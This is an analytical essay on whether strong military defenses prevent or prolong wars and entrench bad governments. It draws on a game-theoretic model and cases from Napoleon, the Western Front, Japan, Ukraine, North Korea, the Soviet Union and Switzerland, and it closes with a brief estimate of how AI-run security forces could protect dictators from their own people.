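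An expensive peace is less stable, because a state at peace has to keep paying for arms while the winner of a war can stop. Bressler and colleagues give Nazi Germany as an example. Its military spending rose from 1 percent of national product in 1933 to 20 percent in 1938, and a senior army official warned that completing the arms program without a war would damage the economy. Hitler armed Germany for conquest, so the example shows at most that the cost of arms made that goal harder to abandon.

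### Why the middle is worst

In the fuller versions of the model, states choose how much to spend on arms. An attacker with arms A wins against a defender with arms D with probability

p = mA / (mA + D).

The number m measures the advantage of attacking. If m is 1/3, an attacker needs three times the defender's arms for an even chance of winning, so defense has a 3:1 advantage.

As attacking becomes easier, each state has to buy more arms to deter the other, which makes peace more expensive. Beyond some point, no amount of arms is enough and war breaks out.

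Once there is a war, extra arms make the most difference when the balance is even. If two states have equal arms and the attacker increases its arms by 10 percent, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 52.4 percent. If the attacker has a 10:1 advantage, the same increase raises its chance only from 90.9 to 91.7 percent. States therefore have less reason to commit everything to a war when attacking is very easy.

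Easy attack also shortens wars. The model treats a war as a series of operations, each costing k, and each has a chance of 1/(m + 1) of ending in stalemate, which leads to another operation. The expected cost of the war is then

c = k(m + 1)/m.

(One equation in the paper inverts this fraction, but the steps before it give this result.) A war takes 1.1 operations on average when attackers have a 10:1 advantage, 2 when the balance is even, and 11 when defenders have a 10:1 advantage.

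If each operation costs 0.1, a war costs 0.2 when the balance is even, as in the earlier example. With the other values unchanged, the model gives the following results.

| Arms an attacker needs for an even chance | Outcome | Share of resources each state spends on arms | Average value to each state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the defender's | Peace | 0% | 12.00 |
| 3 times the defender's | Peace | 6% | 11.38 |
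| 2.1 times the defender's | Peace | 23% | 9.67 |
| Twice the defender's | War | 100% | 7.25 |
| The same as the defender's | War | 100% | 7.75 |
| A tiny fraction of the defender's | War | Almost 0% | 9.25 |

The value falls and then rises, so Bressler and colleagues call the relationship U-shaped. In the top row, a war would be so long and costly that even certain victory would not be worth it, so neither state needs any arms. The researchers call this a Pyrrhic victory and suggest that nuclear weapons may already have the same effect for much of the world.

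The worst row in this example is 2:1, where defenders have a modest advantage. Defense is then strong enough to lengthen the average war from two operations to three, but not strong enough to prevent war. This result depends on the values chosen. The only conclusion that holds in general in the model is that easier attack makes war less harmful once attackers have the advantage.

Strong offense looks better than it should because the last column is an average. In the bottom row, the winner ends up with about 17.5 and the loser with 1, while in the top row both have 12. Strong offense also beats peace only when each state spends more than about 28 percent of its resources on arms, and few countries spend close to that much in peacetime.

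### Moving from offense toward defense

Bressler and colleagues point out that a world in the middle would gain from a move in either direction. Their model may also imply, although they do not say so, that people who try to make the world more defense-dominant could do harm at first. If attackers start with a large advantage, gradually improving defenses could make wars longer and more destructive before it prevents them. In the example, the average value would fall from 9.25 to 7.25 before it rose to 12. If the improvement stopped halfway, states could be stuck at the worst point.

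This is a danger only where attack is easy now. Van Evera argues that great powers have been hard to conquer for two centuries. If he is right, most of them are already on the safer side of the U, and better defenses would help from the start. The exception is a missile shield that weakens nuclear deterrence, because it could make war worth fighting again and push states back toward the middle of the U. A very fast improvement in defenses might also move the world past the middle before anyone had time to start a war, though governments that saw it coming might attack while they still could.

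The model is heavily simplified. It assumes that both states know exactly how strong the advantage is, that no third country can join in, and that a war can end only when one state destroys the other. Bressler and colleagues add that rivalry between states may have benefits the model ignores, and that uniting territory under one government can entrench a bad regime.

It also treats each state as a single actor, so it leaves out the suffering of the people inside. The losing state gets zero whether its people become equal citizens or slaves. A cheap and lasting peace gets the highest score in the table whether the two states are tyrannies or democracies.

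### The Western Front

Napoleon's campaigns fit the idea that easier attack makes wars smaller and quicker. In 1805 he invaded Austria with about 210,000 men and took Vienna in just over two months. In 1806 he invaded Prussia with about 160,000 and reached Berlin in 19 days. Russia was poorer and farther away, so his army could not feed itself from the land. He spent months preparing for the invasion of 1812 and took 685,000 men, most of whom died, deserted or became prisoners. But these quick victories over Austria and Prussia did not end the fighting in Europe. Austria fought him again in 1809, and Prussia joined the coalition that defeated him.

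The Western Front of the First World War is the standard example of a defensive stalemate. In *The Tactical Defense Becomes Dominant Again*, Hammes (2021) argues that defenders dominated the battlefield from the late US Civil War until near the end of the First World War. They did so because rifles and cannon had improved, governments could make these weapons in huge numbers, pay for them and raise mass armies, and troops had learned to dig in. Anyone who moved above ground was quickly seen and shot at.

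In 1915 Britain and France attacked repeatedly and gained very little ground. In Champagne that autumn the French had three times as many men and guns as the Germans facing them and still could not break through. The German commander, Erich von Falkenhayn, concluded that the way to win was to make the French attack. In 1916 he planned to threaten Verdun, seize the high ground nearby and destroy the French counterattacks with artillery. He expected five French casualties for every two German ones. But German troops advanced beyond the positions he had planned for and failed to take some of the high ground. The battle lasted most of the year, and the two sides suffered similar numbers of casualties, more than 700,000 in total.

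Bressler and colleagues describe a "rope-a-dope" strategy, in which a state wants a war but would rather have its enemy attack. The name comes from the fight in which Muhammad Ali leaned on the ropes and let George Foreman tire himself out. So a defensive advantage doesn't always discourage a government from seeking war if it has enough to gain from winning.

The case also fits the model poorly because Europe's leaders misjudged the balance. If three-to-one superiority was not enough for an attacker, the states in the worked example would have stayed at peace and spent little on arms. But Germany and France launched their main attacks within days of each other. The strength of the defense then made the war longer, and even after leaders discovered their mistake, neither side would stop on terms the other would accept. The Western Front is therefore strong evidence that defense can prolong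 a war that has already begun, but much weaker evidence that it makes wars more likely.

The stalemate also did not last. In the spring of 1918 the Germans broke through several times with small groups of specially trained infantry, who advanced behind a moving artillery barrage. The Allies then pushed them back over a hundred days with tanks and many smaller attacks along the front, which were harder to predict than one huge attack. A long war gives both sides time and a strong reason to find a way through the other's defenses. People who expect strong defenses to produce a permanent stalemate would need to explain why neither side would find one again.

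Many other attackers have expected a short war and got a long one. Bressler and colleagues list Japan, which invaded Korea in 1592 and China in 1937, as well as Austria-Hungary in Serbia (1914), Germany in the Soviet Union (1941), North Korea in South Korea (1950), and Iraq in Iran (1980). If governments are this bad at judging the balance between offense and defense, a strong defense will prevent fewer wars than the model implies, and the wars that do start will be long.

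### Japan's Warring States period

From about 1467 to 1600, hundreds of warlords fought for control of Japan. At first, their armies were loose collections of small bands, rarely more than a few dozen fighters each, that joined a warlord in return for an agreed reward. Such an army was hard to keep together after a victory, so a warlord could seldom hold much new territory. The warlords also built networks of castles that were hard to capture. No warlord could defeat all the others, and the wars continued for more than a century.

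Three warlords, Oda Nobunaga, Toyotomi Hideyoshi and Tokugawa Ieyasu, changed this in the late sixteenth century. They built large, permanent, professional armies, and Hideyoshi learned to take castles quickly, usually with few casualties, by surrounding them and using siege cannon. Tokugawa won the decisive battle of Sekigahara in 1600, and Japan was then largely at peace until the 1860s.

This is the best case for the view that easier conquest can end a long stalemate, but unification also led to a war abroad. After uniting Japan in 1590, Hideyoshi had perhaps the most powerful army in the world and no rivals left to fight at home. He had also won over many warlords by promising them riches from new conquests. In 1592 he invaded Korea, where six years of war killed at least hundreds of thousands of people and possibly millions. The two-state model leaves out these deaths because it ends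 when one state defeats the other.

The peace also came with a strict government. The Tokugawa rulers persecuted Christians and, from the 1630s, forbade nearly all Japanese to leave the country. A farmer might well have preferred this to another century of war, but the model doesn't account for such preferences.

Bressler and colleagues find the same pattern in ancient China. Van Evera draws the opposite lesson from the same wars because he emphasizes the massacres, while they emphasize the peace that followed. That peace was short, since the Ch'in dynasty collapsed within about fifteen years and another civil war preceded the long-lived Han dynasty.

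Japan is harder to explain under the standard view than the Western Front is. The warlords had generations to learn how difficult conquest was, so a simple mistake about the balance cannot explain a century of war. Perhaps castles were hard to take but raiding and small gains were still worthwhile. Or defense may have been strong enough to prevent victory but too weak to deter attacks, as in the middle rows of the table. Nobody has measured the balance well enough to choose between these explanations.

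### The war in Ukraine

Russia seized more than 60,000 square kilometers of Ukraine within weeks of invading in February 2022, according to The Moscow Times (2026). It has advanced far more slowly since then. In 2025 it gained an average of 13.24 square kilometers a day, according to the Ukrainian news outlet 112.ua, which used figures from the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. That is about 4,800 square kilometers over the year, or less than 1 percent of Ukraine. At the start of 2026 Russia held just under a fifth of the country.

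The fighting in the eastern town of Pokrovsk shows how slow an attack can be. Russian troops entered the town, which covers about 30 square kilometers, by the end of July 2025. Four months later they had advanced an average of 0.12 kilometers a day and firmly held only 66 percent of the town, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 26, 2025* (2025).

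Russia's advance stopped in 2026. In October Russia took about 140 square kilometers but lost about 167, a net loss of 27, by the institute's count in Critical Threats' *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 1, 2026* (2026). Using the same institute's figures, Saillofest reports in *Les pertes de l'armée russe ont doublé en un an* (2026) that Russia took 196 square kilometers in November but gained less than 20 on balance. From March to November it lost about 300 square kilometers overall. The front now moves so little that observers disagree about its direction. Costenko reports in *ЗСУ вдалося відвоювати у листопаді 88 км² територій* (2026) that Ukraine won back 88 square kilometers in November and Russia lost ground on balance.

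Russia has suffered very heavy losses for this. Ukraine's military estimated Russian losses at 54,400 in October and 68,104 in November, each a monthly record for the war at the time. The November figure is about 350 people per square kilometer that Russia took, and more than 3,400 per square kilometer of net gain. These are one side's estimates of its enemy's losses, and EconoTimes' *Ukraine Estimates Record 68,104 Russian Personnel Losses in November* (2026) notes that they do not separate the dead from the wounded.

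Drones are part of the reason attackers suffer such heavy losses. Hammes predicted in 2021 that defenders would be able to watch the battlefield through satellites, drones and other sensors without giving away their positions, while attackers would have to move and so reveal themselves. He thought a defender might launch hundreds or even thousands of cheap attack drones at each advancing brigade. He also gave an important exception, Azerbaijan's successful attack with modern weapons on Armenian forces who defended themselves with twentieth-century weapons and ideas.

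Drones can help attackers too. In late 2025 Russia used them to cut off supplies to Ukrainian troops around Pokrovsk, a method that Kyiv Post's *ISW Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 5, 2025* (2025) compares to using aircraft to block the roads behind a front. It worked there after months of effort. But Russia could not repeat the success elsewhere, possibly because it had enough of the necessary equipment for only one area at a time, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 7, 2025* (2025). So far, drones seem to have helped defenders more, though either side could still change this.

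The slow front has not protected Ukraine's cities. Russia has been increasing its missile and drone attacks, and in early December 2026 it struck in daylight on three consecutive days (Bern, 2026, *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 3, 2026*). The institute thinks one reason is probably that Russia's losses at the front exceed its recruitment. An Amnesty International official has also accused Russia of deliberately attacking heating and energy supplies before the winter (Cole, 2026, *Map shows Russia losing ground amid heaviest casualties since start of war*). A defense against conquest may therefore lead an attacker to do more harm in other ways.

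The war in Ukraine fits the fear that strong defense leads to long stalemates better than the hope that it prevents war. But Ukraine is still an independent country, which is what supporters of its defense wanted most. If attack had been easier, the war might have ended in 2022 with far fewer deaths in battle. That could count as an improvement in the model, because the model leaves out what would have happened to Ukrainians under occupation.

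It is also too early to call the stalemate permanent. In the newsletter *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn*, the analyst Jomini of the West (2026) thinks Russia's autumn offensive in the Donbas is very likely spent, but does not think the war has turned in Ukraine's favor.

### Whether to stop a war that nobody is winning

If strong defenses make victory rare, more wars will have to end by agreement. The strategist Edward Luttwak argued in a 1999 essay, *Give War a Chance*, that outsiders often make lasting peace harder to reach. Wars bring peace when one side wins or both are exhausted, he wrote, but a ceasefire imposed too early lets both sides rest, recruit and rearm. For example, United Nations truces gave the armies time to recover during the Arab-Israeli war of 1948. He also thought that aid to refugees could prolong a conflict by feeding fighters and keeping displaced people close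 to the border.

The political scientist Monica Duffy Toft found some support for this in *Ending Civil Wars* (2010). She compared civil wars from 1940 to 2002, and those that ended in a negotiated settlement were more likely to start again than those one side won. Peace was most secure after rebel victories. She argued that settlements usually promise benefits to both sides but leave nobody able to punish a side that breaks the agreement. Her solution was to put much more emphasis on reforming the army and police in settlements, not simply to let people fight.

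One of Toft's cases is Uganda, where Yoweri Museveni's rebels won in 1986. The victory brought a more stable government, but Museveni was still president almost forty years later. A decisive victory can end a war and also remove everyone who might have limited the winner's power.

Virginia Page Fortna, also a political scientist, reached a more hopeful conclusion about ceasefires. In *Peace Time* (2004), she studied wars between states and found that peace lasted longer when agreements included measures such as demilitarized zones and outside monitors. In *Does Peacekeeping Work?* (2008), she found that peacekeepers reduced the risk of another civil war by more than half.

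Simple comparisons can hide the benefit of peacekeeping because peacekeepers tend to go where peace is least secure. Suppose that difficult conflicts restart 60 percent of the time without peacekeepers and 30 percent of the time with them, while easy ones restart 20 percent of the time without peacekeepers. If peacekeepers go to all the difficult conflicts and none of the easy ones, 30 percent of conflicts with peacekeepers will restart, compared with 20 percent of those without, so peacekeeping will look harmful even though it halves the risk in the difficult conflicts.

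The same problem affects comparisons between victories and settlements. Wars often end in a settlement because the sides are evenly matched, and evenly matched enemies may be more likely to fight again however the war ends. Fortna agrees that peace between states is more fragile after a draw than after a clear victory, but this doesn't mean outsiders could have produced a clear victory by staying away.

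In a strongly defended world, probably neither side could win decisively, so Luttwak's advice to let wars run their course would mean waiting for exhaustion. That took four years on the Western Front and has not happened in Ukraine after almost five. But strong defenses should also make a ceasefire easier to keep, because neither side can gain much by breaking it suddenly. The Korean armistice of 1953 has held between two heavily armed states without a peace treaty.

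The terms of a ceasefire can also change the balance. Russia has demanded that Ukraine withdraw from the Donbas as a condition for peace. The part Ukraine still holds includes a belt of heavily fortified cities that Russia has been unable to capture. Giving them up might stop the fighting, but a later Russian attack would start from beyond Ukraine's best defenses. A ceasefire that left both sides in strong positions would be less vulnerable to Luttwak's objection, although both might have to pay for large armies for decades.

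### What evidence would settle the question

In his 1995 conference paper *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, James Fearon observed that tests of whether offensive advantages cause war had fallen behind the theory. In 2021, Blagden was still asking, in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, whether there is a meaningful balance that substantially affects how likely and severe wars are.

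Part of the problem is how researchers decide whether offense or defense had the advantage. Fearon suggested judging by the wars themselves: defense dominates if wars between roughly equal enemies are long and have few decisive battles, and offense dominates if they are short and decisive. This is a sensible way to describe past wars, but it cannot be used to test whether strong defense makes wars longer, because it already counts long wars as evidence of strong defense. It would also classify Japan's Warring States period as defense-dominant simply because the wars lasted so long.

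A better test would compare pairs of rival states, including many that never fought, because a study of wars alone would include only cases in which defense failed to prevent war. It would estimate each pair's offense-defense balance before any war began, using the cost of both sides' forces, the terrain and the results of exercises or simulations. Researchers would also need to record what leaders believed about the balance at the time, so that a war like that of 1914 did not count against strong defense.

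Researchers could then compare how often pairs of states went to war, how long the wars lasted, how many people died and how much the states spent on arms in peacetime. If the standard view is right, total losses from war and arms spending per decade should fall steadily as defense gets stronger. If Bressler and colleagues are right, they should be highest near the middle of the range of defensive strength, with heavy peacetime arms spending just before peace breaks down. Losses that stayed high even where defense was very strong, because the few wars lasted so long, would support the fear of endless stalemates.

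A count of the people harmed by a war would have to include those whom the winners killed or oppressed after the fighting stopped. Without them, a quick conquest will almost always look less harmful than a long defense.

For ceasefires, the most useful cases would be similar stalemates in which outsiders stepped in or stayed away for reasons unrelated to the war, such as a veto at the United Nations over some other dispute. The spread of cheap drones may provide another test, since it is changing the defense of many borders at about the same time. The war in Ukraine will look like an exception if states that adopt drones fight less often over the next decade, and like an early example of a wider pattern if they fight as often as before and take longer to stop.

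## Does safety from conquest keep bad governments in power?

MacAskill worries that strong defenses built with future technology could protect bad rulers. Many past rulers were also safe from conquest, and some fell anyway. Their subjects' fate depended largely on who owned the defenses and whom those defenses kept out.

### Castles and private power

The historian Carroll Quigley (1983), in *Introduction to Weapons Systems and Political Stability*, defined the superiority of defensive weapons as the ability to say "No" to orders and to sustain that "No". A lord with a castle, for example, could disobey a king whose army could not capture it. Quigley concluded that political units become smaller and more numerous when defense is strong, and that if it stays strong for long enough, the state disappears and "all authority will be private authority". He thought this had happened in Europe around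 1000 BCE and again around 1000 CE, when castles divided the continent into many small areas under local lords.

Such a world is decentralized, but most people in it are not free. The castle protected a lord's household and income from his own peasants as well as from the king and rival lords. Quigley estimates that around 1100, fewer than one man in a hundred could afford a castle or a knight's equipment. Each mounted fighter lived off the work of more than a hundred peasants, who had no way to refuse orders.

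Quigley therefore paid as much attention to the price of weapons as to whether they favored defense. He called weapons "amateur" if an ordinary man could buy them with a year's savings and learn to use them within months, and "specialist" if they were expensive and hard to use. Around 1880 an American could buy a Colt revolver or a Winchester rifle for little more than $100, and in Quigley's view no government had anything better. A minority cannot easily force its will on a majority under those conditions. Quigley linked cheap weapons with democracy in ancient Athens and the nineteenth-century United States, and expensive ones, from war chariots to jet aircraft, with authoritarian rule.

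These are broad claims about five thousand years of history, and Quigley allows many exceptions. For example, better rifles strengthened defenders between 1815 and 1865, so his theory implies that the small German states should have survived. He explains that railways and the telegraph helped Prussia overcome them. He also accepts that political change may come a century after the change in weapons. This flexibility makes his theory hard to refute, but his point about cost explains why strong defenses can spread power among lords without giving any to the people below them.

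Cannon that could breach their walls were only one reason the lords lost their independence. The sociologist Charles Tilly (1985), in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, points out that engineers soon designed new fortifications that offset much of the cannon's advantage. These cost so much that they favored rulers with large tax revenues. Kings also disarmed the lords by political means. The Tudors broke up the English nobility's private armies, destroyed their fortresses and discouraged their tenants from fighting for them. In France, Louis XIII began destroying the castles of rebel lords in the 1620s, but the crown took another half-century to gain a real monopoly of force.

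### The bargain over taxes

Tilly compared these kings to gangsters who sell protection, often from dangers they have created. In an example he borrowed from the economic historian Frederic Lane, a prince can hold off foreign enemies and control his subjects for 50 million pounds a year, but he collects 75 million in taxes and keeps 25 million as profit. His subjects would like to pay less, but they can't switch to another protector.

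War gave them some bargaining power. Rulers who wanted to survive needed soldiers, loans and much more tax. Britain's wars against Napoleon raised its taxes from 15 to 24 percent of national income. Tilly argued that where people resisted strongly enough, rulers had to offer them something in return, such as guarantees of rights, courts of appeal and representative assemblies. These later limited what rulers could do. On this account, the fear of conquest made European governments stronger and some of them more accountable.

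Safety from conquest could be bad for the governed, because a ruler who doesn't need his subjects' help to defend the country has less reason to bargain with them. Tilly thought this was happening in many of the countries that became independent after 1945. Foreign powers armed and trained these countries' armies, and in some cases also guaranteed the countries' borders. The officers had never had to make concessions to taxpayers, and no other organization was strong enough to stop them from seizing power.

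Tilly admitted that his essay contained "no evidence worthy of the name", but later researchers have tested part of the theory. *War Did Make States* (Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues, 2023) compared changes in Europe's borders between 1490 and 1790 with a list of 346 wars between states. Over that period, the number of states fell from 263 to 215. The chance that two random places in Europe belonged to the same state rose from 9 to 23 percent, roughly equivalent to going from eleven equal-sized states to four or five. States that had spent at least a quarter of the period at war were much larger than the rest. Prussia and Russia grew mainly through war, although France gained slightly more land peacefully than through war. The evidence about losers was weaker, since states that had already lost land in war were not clearly more likely to lose more.

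So war helped build large states, but they were not always good to live in. Prussia had to match the armies of much bigger neighbors, and the effort militarized much of German life. The same pressure forced some rulers to call parliaments but led others to build a police force and a bureaucracy that let them rule without one.

### Borders that rarely move

Since 1945 governments have had much less reason to fear that a neighbor will annex their land. Zacher (2001), in *The Territorial Integrity Norm*, describes this change as a growing norm among states against using force to change borders. About 80 percent of wars over territory before 1945 ended with some of it changing hands, compared with about 30 percent since then. Zacher attributes the change partly to rich countries' fear that a border dispute could start another major war, and partly to the growing importance of trade.

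Other researchers doubt that the norm is responsible. Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, used more complete data and found that attempts to take part of a country remained far more common than earlier studies had reported. Governments now tend to seize small areas with few people and no garrison, and hope the victim will not go to war over them. Altman concludes that conquest has declined because states have become more reluctant to risk war. O'Mahoney (2024), in *The Ripple Effects of the Illegitimacy of War*, also argues that a norm about territory cannot adequately explain the change. Tanisha Fazal, a political scientist who studies how states die, describes Russia's invasion of Ukraine as the most threatening test of the norm since the Second World War.

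Whatever the cause, a country now has a good chance of surviving even if its government cannot defend or run it. Iraq overran Kuwait in two days in 1990, and an American-led coalition restored Kuwait's independence. Somalia's government collapsed in 1991, and no neighbor annexed the country.

The political scientist Boaz Atzili argues in *The Virtues and Vices of Fixed Territorial Ownership* that fixed borders help regions where most states are strong and mostly harm regions where most are weak. In the past, a weak state either reformed or lost its land to a stronger one. Now it can stay weak indefinitely, which makes civil war more likely. The fighting may then spread as refugees and rebels cross the border, or as neighbors intervene to help their ethnic relatives or to steal minerals.

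Atzili tested this in his book *Good Fences, Bad Neighbors* (2012) by comparing four countries in detail and two more briefly. He judged each state's strength by six things: its control over the use of force, its ability to tax, the quality of its bureaucracy, the reach of its schools and courts, how far from the capital it provided services, and how much its people identified with it.

| Case | Could it permanently lose territory? | What happened |
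|---|---|---|
| Brandenburg-Prussia, 1640–1740 | Yes | It went from a minor German state to a strong one |
| Argentina, 1810–1880 | Yes, but it faced less danger | It grew moderately stronger |
| Poland-Lithuania, 1648–1795 | Yes | It failed to reform, and its neighbors divided it among themselves |
| Lebanon, 1950–2006 | Very unlikely | It stayed weak and had a civil war and two foreign occupations |
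| Congo, 1960–2006 | Very unlikely | It stayed weak, and several neighbors fought on its soil |
| Israel, 1920–1967 | Yes, since its neighbors rejected its right to exist | It became a strong state |

Atzili concludes that the cases largely support his argument. Reviewers in a forum on the book were divided (Van Evera, Kacowicz and colleagues (2012), in *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 5*). Van Evera, the main defender of the view that easy conquest causes war, called Atzili's arguments persuasive. Hendrik Spruyt thought the cases were too familiar to be a hard test. He also asked why groups in Lebanon and Congo had allied with foreign armies against their domestic rivals instead of uniting to resist those armies. Cameron Thies noted that the outcome often depended on particular leaders, such as Mobutu Sese Seko, who stole much of Congo's revenue. Arie Kacowicz questioned whether wars over territory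 had strengthened Argentina at all, apart from a genocidal campaign against its indigenous people.

Atzili replied that only a threat to a state's formal borders gives its leaders enough reason to strengthen the state. Syrian and Israeli troops occupied parts of Lebanon for years, but neither country tried to annex that land, so the occupations did not unite the Lebanese.

That reply also limits what the book can show about a defense-dominant world. Lebanon and Congo had fixed borders but almost no defenses, and foreign armies moved in and out of both. If defense were dominant, those armies could not have entered, and less of the fighting would have spread from one country to another. The first part of Atzili's argument, that a government with no fear of losing territory has less reason to improve, might still apply. Even if it does, it doesn't follow that such a government can never fall.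 Mobutu ruled for 32 years with a good deal of Western help, and then in 1997 rebels with Rwandan and Ugandan support drove him out without moving the border. A much larger war followed within about a year, and the new president was not much better.

### North Korea

North Korea is the clearest modern case of a brutal government that no foreign army can remove without unacceptable losses. The Kim family has ruled since 1948, and the country tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. A 2022 law calls for an immediate nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the command system for the country's nuclear forces. The law also permits nuclear use in response to an attack on its leaders, so the deterrent is openly meant to protect the regime as well as the territory.

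North Koreans have suffered terribly under this government. Stephan Haggard and Marcus Noland estimate in *Famine in North Korea* (2007) that a famine in the 1990s killed 600,000 to a million people, or 3 to 5 percent of the population. In 2014 a United Nations commission of inquiry found that the state was committing crimes against humanity, including murder, torture, enslavement and deliberate starvation. It estimated that four large camps held 80,000 to 120,000 political prisoners. Any attempt to rescue these people by force could now lead to nuclear attacks on Seoul or Tokyo.

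However, the regime had lasted 58 years before its first nuclear test. China saved it in 1950 by sending an army when American and South Korean troops had nearly reached the Chinese border, and the two countries have had a defense treaty since 1961. In 1994 the United States considered bombing North Korea's main nuclear site. It held back partly because a war would have been extremely destructive, with much of North Korea's artillery within range of Seoul. The camps and the famine both came before the bomb, and neither led to an invasion.

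China also sustains North Korea's economy, accounting for more than 90 percent of the country's recorded trade in most recent years. It sends back many of the North Korean refugees it catches.

*Pyongyang's Survival Strategy* (2010), by the political scientists Daniel Byman and Jennifer Lind, describes the regime's methods at home. The regime controls information, punishes whole families for one member's offense, and buys the loyalty of a small elite with luxuries and good jobs. To prevent coups, it has several security agencies watch the army and one another. It has also become very good at stopping people from leaving. The number of North Koreans who reached the South fell from about 2,900 in 2009 to 67 in 2022, after the government cited the pandemic to build new fences and tighten its patrols.

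The best argument that nuclear weapons help governments stay in power comes from Libya. Muammar Gaddafi gave up his nuclear program in 2003. When Libyans rebelled in 2011, NATO aircraft attacked his forces and the rebels won. North Korea's foreign ministry said at the time that Libya had been foolish to disarm. If North Koreans rebelled, the bomb would make it much more dangerous for anyone to help them. But China and the secret police were already keeping the North Korean regime in power, so the bomb has mostly been a backup so far.

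### The Soviet Union

The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991 even though it had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads and no realistic fear of invasion. Its breakup is the strongest single piece of evidence that safety from conquest does not make a government permanent.

Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, hoped to save the Soviet system by reforming it. He relaxed censorship, allowed contested elections in 1989, and declined to send troops when the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell that year. Once people could organize, many in the non-Russian republics wanted independence. In August 1991 hardliners put Gorbachev under house arrest and sent tanks into Moscow, but some troops joined the crowd, and an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament. The coup collapsed in three days. In December more than 90 percent of Ukrainian voters chose independence, and the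 Soviet Union dissolved within weeks.

Foreign pressure played a part. The Soviet government was probably spending 15 percent or more of national output on its armed forces, and its leaders could see that living standards were falling behind the West's. Boris Yeltsin, who led the resistance to the coup, had visited an ordinary supermarket in Texas two years earlier and was shaken by how much food it had. But none of this required anyone to threaten Soviet territory. The political scientist Kenneth Oye argued in a 1995 essay that nuclear weapons had even made reform easier, because a government that could deter any attack could safely give up its buffer states and cut its army.

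The earlier history also counts against the idea that fear of conquest improves governments. Stalin committed his worst crimes at home in the 1930s, when Soviet leaders feared invasion, and he used that fear to justify forced industrialization. He told factory managers in 1931 that the country had ten years to catch up or its enemies would crush it. The regime became much less murderous after 1953, when it already had nuclear weapons.

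Still, the Soviet collapse depended on a leader who was unwilling to kill large numbers of people and on soldiers who would not do it for his rivals. Nuclear weapons also protected China's government from invasion when it faced huge protests in 1989. At least one general refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but enough others obeyed, and the Communist Party is still in power. Russia's freedom did not last either. Vladimir Putin has dominated the country since 2000, and the nuclear arsenal he inherited protects him too.

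### Switzerland

Switzerland, Buterin's favorite example of a well-defended free society, began by defending itself with cheap weapons. Farmers and townsmen with halberds and pikes defeated Habsburg knights at Morgarten in 1315 and Sempach in 1386. Quigley argued that political power tends to spread more widely when men fight on foot, because more of the community has to fight. In several mountain cantons, the men who fought also met in the open air to vote on laws. They were defending their communities against an outside lord, and because they were the army, no local ruler could easily turn it against them.

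Terrain was only part of their protection. Quigley also credits rivalry among Switzerland's neighbors, since any power that tried to take the country would have had to worry about the others. Belgium, which is mostly flat, owed its independence to the same kind of rivalry.

But the Swiss did not share their self-government with everyone they ruled. Bern, which a few rich families controlled, conquered the French-speaking region of Vaud in 1536 and governed it for more than 250 years. Other cantons held what are now Thurgau and Ticino as subject territories. Those arrangements ended only when a French army invaded in 1798. The French looted Bern's treasury and killed several hundred people while putting down a revolt in Nidwalden, so few Swiss remember them as liberators. But Napoleon's settlement of 1803 made Vaud, Thurgau and Ticino full cantons. Switzerland, which d/acc takes as its model,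 is therefore one of the better historical examples of conquest doing some good.

After Napoleon's fall, the Swiss largely reformed their government themselves. A civil war in 1847 lasted less than a month and killed about a hundred people, and the next year the winners wrote a federal constitution that still shapes the country. Women could not vote in national elections until 1971 because a majority of male voters had refused to allow it. Secure self-government protected the power of people who already had a say, so anyone excluded had to persuade them to share it.

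### A divided Europe

Switzerland was one of hundreds of independent states in Europe. Rome had ruled most of the continent's population, but no later empire came close to doing so for long. In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the historian Walter Scheidel argues that this division made modern economic growth and freedom possible. Rulers who suppressed useful ideas or drove away merchants risked falling behind their rivals, and people persecuted by one ruler could move to another's territory.

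After the Emperor Charles V declared Martin Luther an outlaw in 1521, for example, the ruler of Saxony hid him in the Wartburg, a hilltop castle, where he translated the New Testament into German. Castles helped barons exploit their peasants, but they could also protect dissenters. Later, John Locke fled from England to the Netherlands. After Louis XIV outlawed Protestant worship in 1685, perhaps 200,000 French Protestants left the country. Louis had forbidden them to go, but he could not guard every road and harbor, and the Dutch, English and Prussians welcomed them.

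In *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (2023), Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, Mark Koyama and colleagues tested whether geography explains Europe's division. They divided the world map into small hexagons, each beginning as an independent state, and simulated centuries of war between neighbors. Fertile land made a state stronger, while mountains and other obstacles made conquest harder. In most runs China united and Europe stayed divided, as in real history. Difficult terrain was enough to produce this result, but the model also produced it without difficult terrain, because northern China has a large, fertile plain from which one state could dominate the rest, and Europe has no equivalent. Natural defenses are therefore one of several plausible causes of Europe's division.

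This history is stronger evidence for the benefits of having many states than for the benefits of making them perfectly safe. Europe's rulers were hard to conquer but never entirely secure, and Louis XIV's neighbors welcomed skilled refugees partly because they feared him. If every state had been completely safe, the persecuted might still have found somewhere to go, but rulers would have had less reason to compete for them. Competition among Europe's rulers also brought centuries of war, including the Thirty Years' War, which killed millions.

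### What has removed dictators, and whether AI would stop it

In all these cases, people inside the country did more than foreign armies to remove or restrain bad governments. *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), by the political scientist Milan Svolik, shows the same pattern in how 303 authoritarian leaders lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008.

| How the leader lost power | Number of leaders | Share |
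|---|---|---|
| Coup by members of the regime | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to become a democracy | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Perfect defenses against foreigners would have saved only 16 of these leaders. The true effect of foreign pressure is somewhat larger, because a military defeat can lead to a change of government at home. Argentina's generals lost power after they failed to keep the Falkland Islands in 1982, and Greece's fell in 1974 after their attempt to take over Cyprus provoked a Turkish invasion. But both had attacked first, and strong defenses would make such attacks fail more often. Svolik also counts all removals alike, although a coup usually replaces one dictator with another.

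Safety from conquest matters little while rulers face so many threats at home, but it would matter a good deal more if AI-run police and armies protected them from their own people. Suppose such forces had prevented nine out of ten of the coups, uprisings and forced transitions in the table. They would have kept 240 leaders in power, fifteen times as many as perfect border defenses would have. Only about 63 removals would have remained, and foreign intervention would have caused a quarter of them instead of a twentieth.

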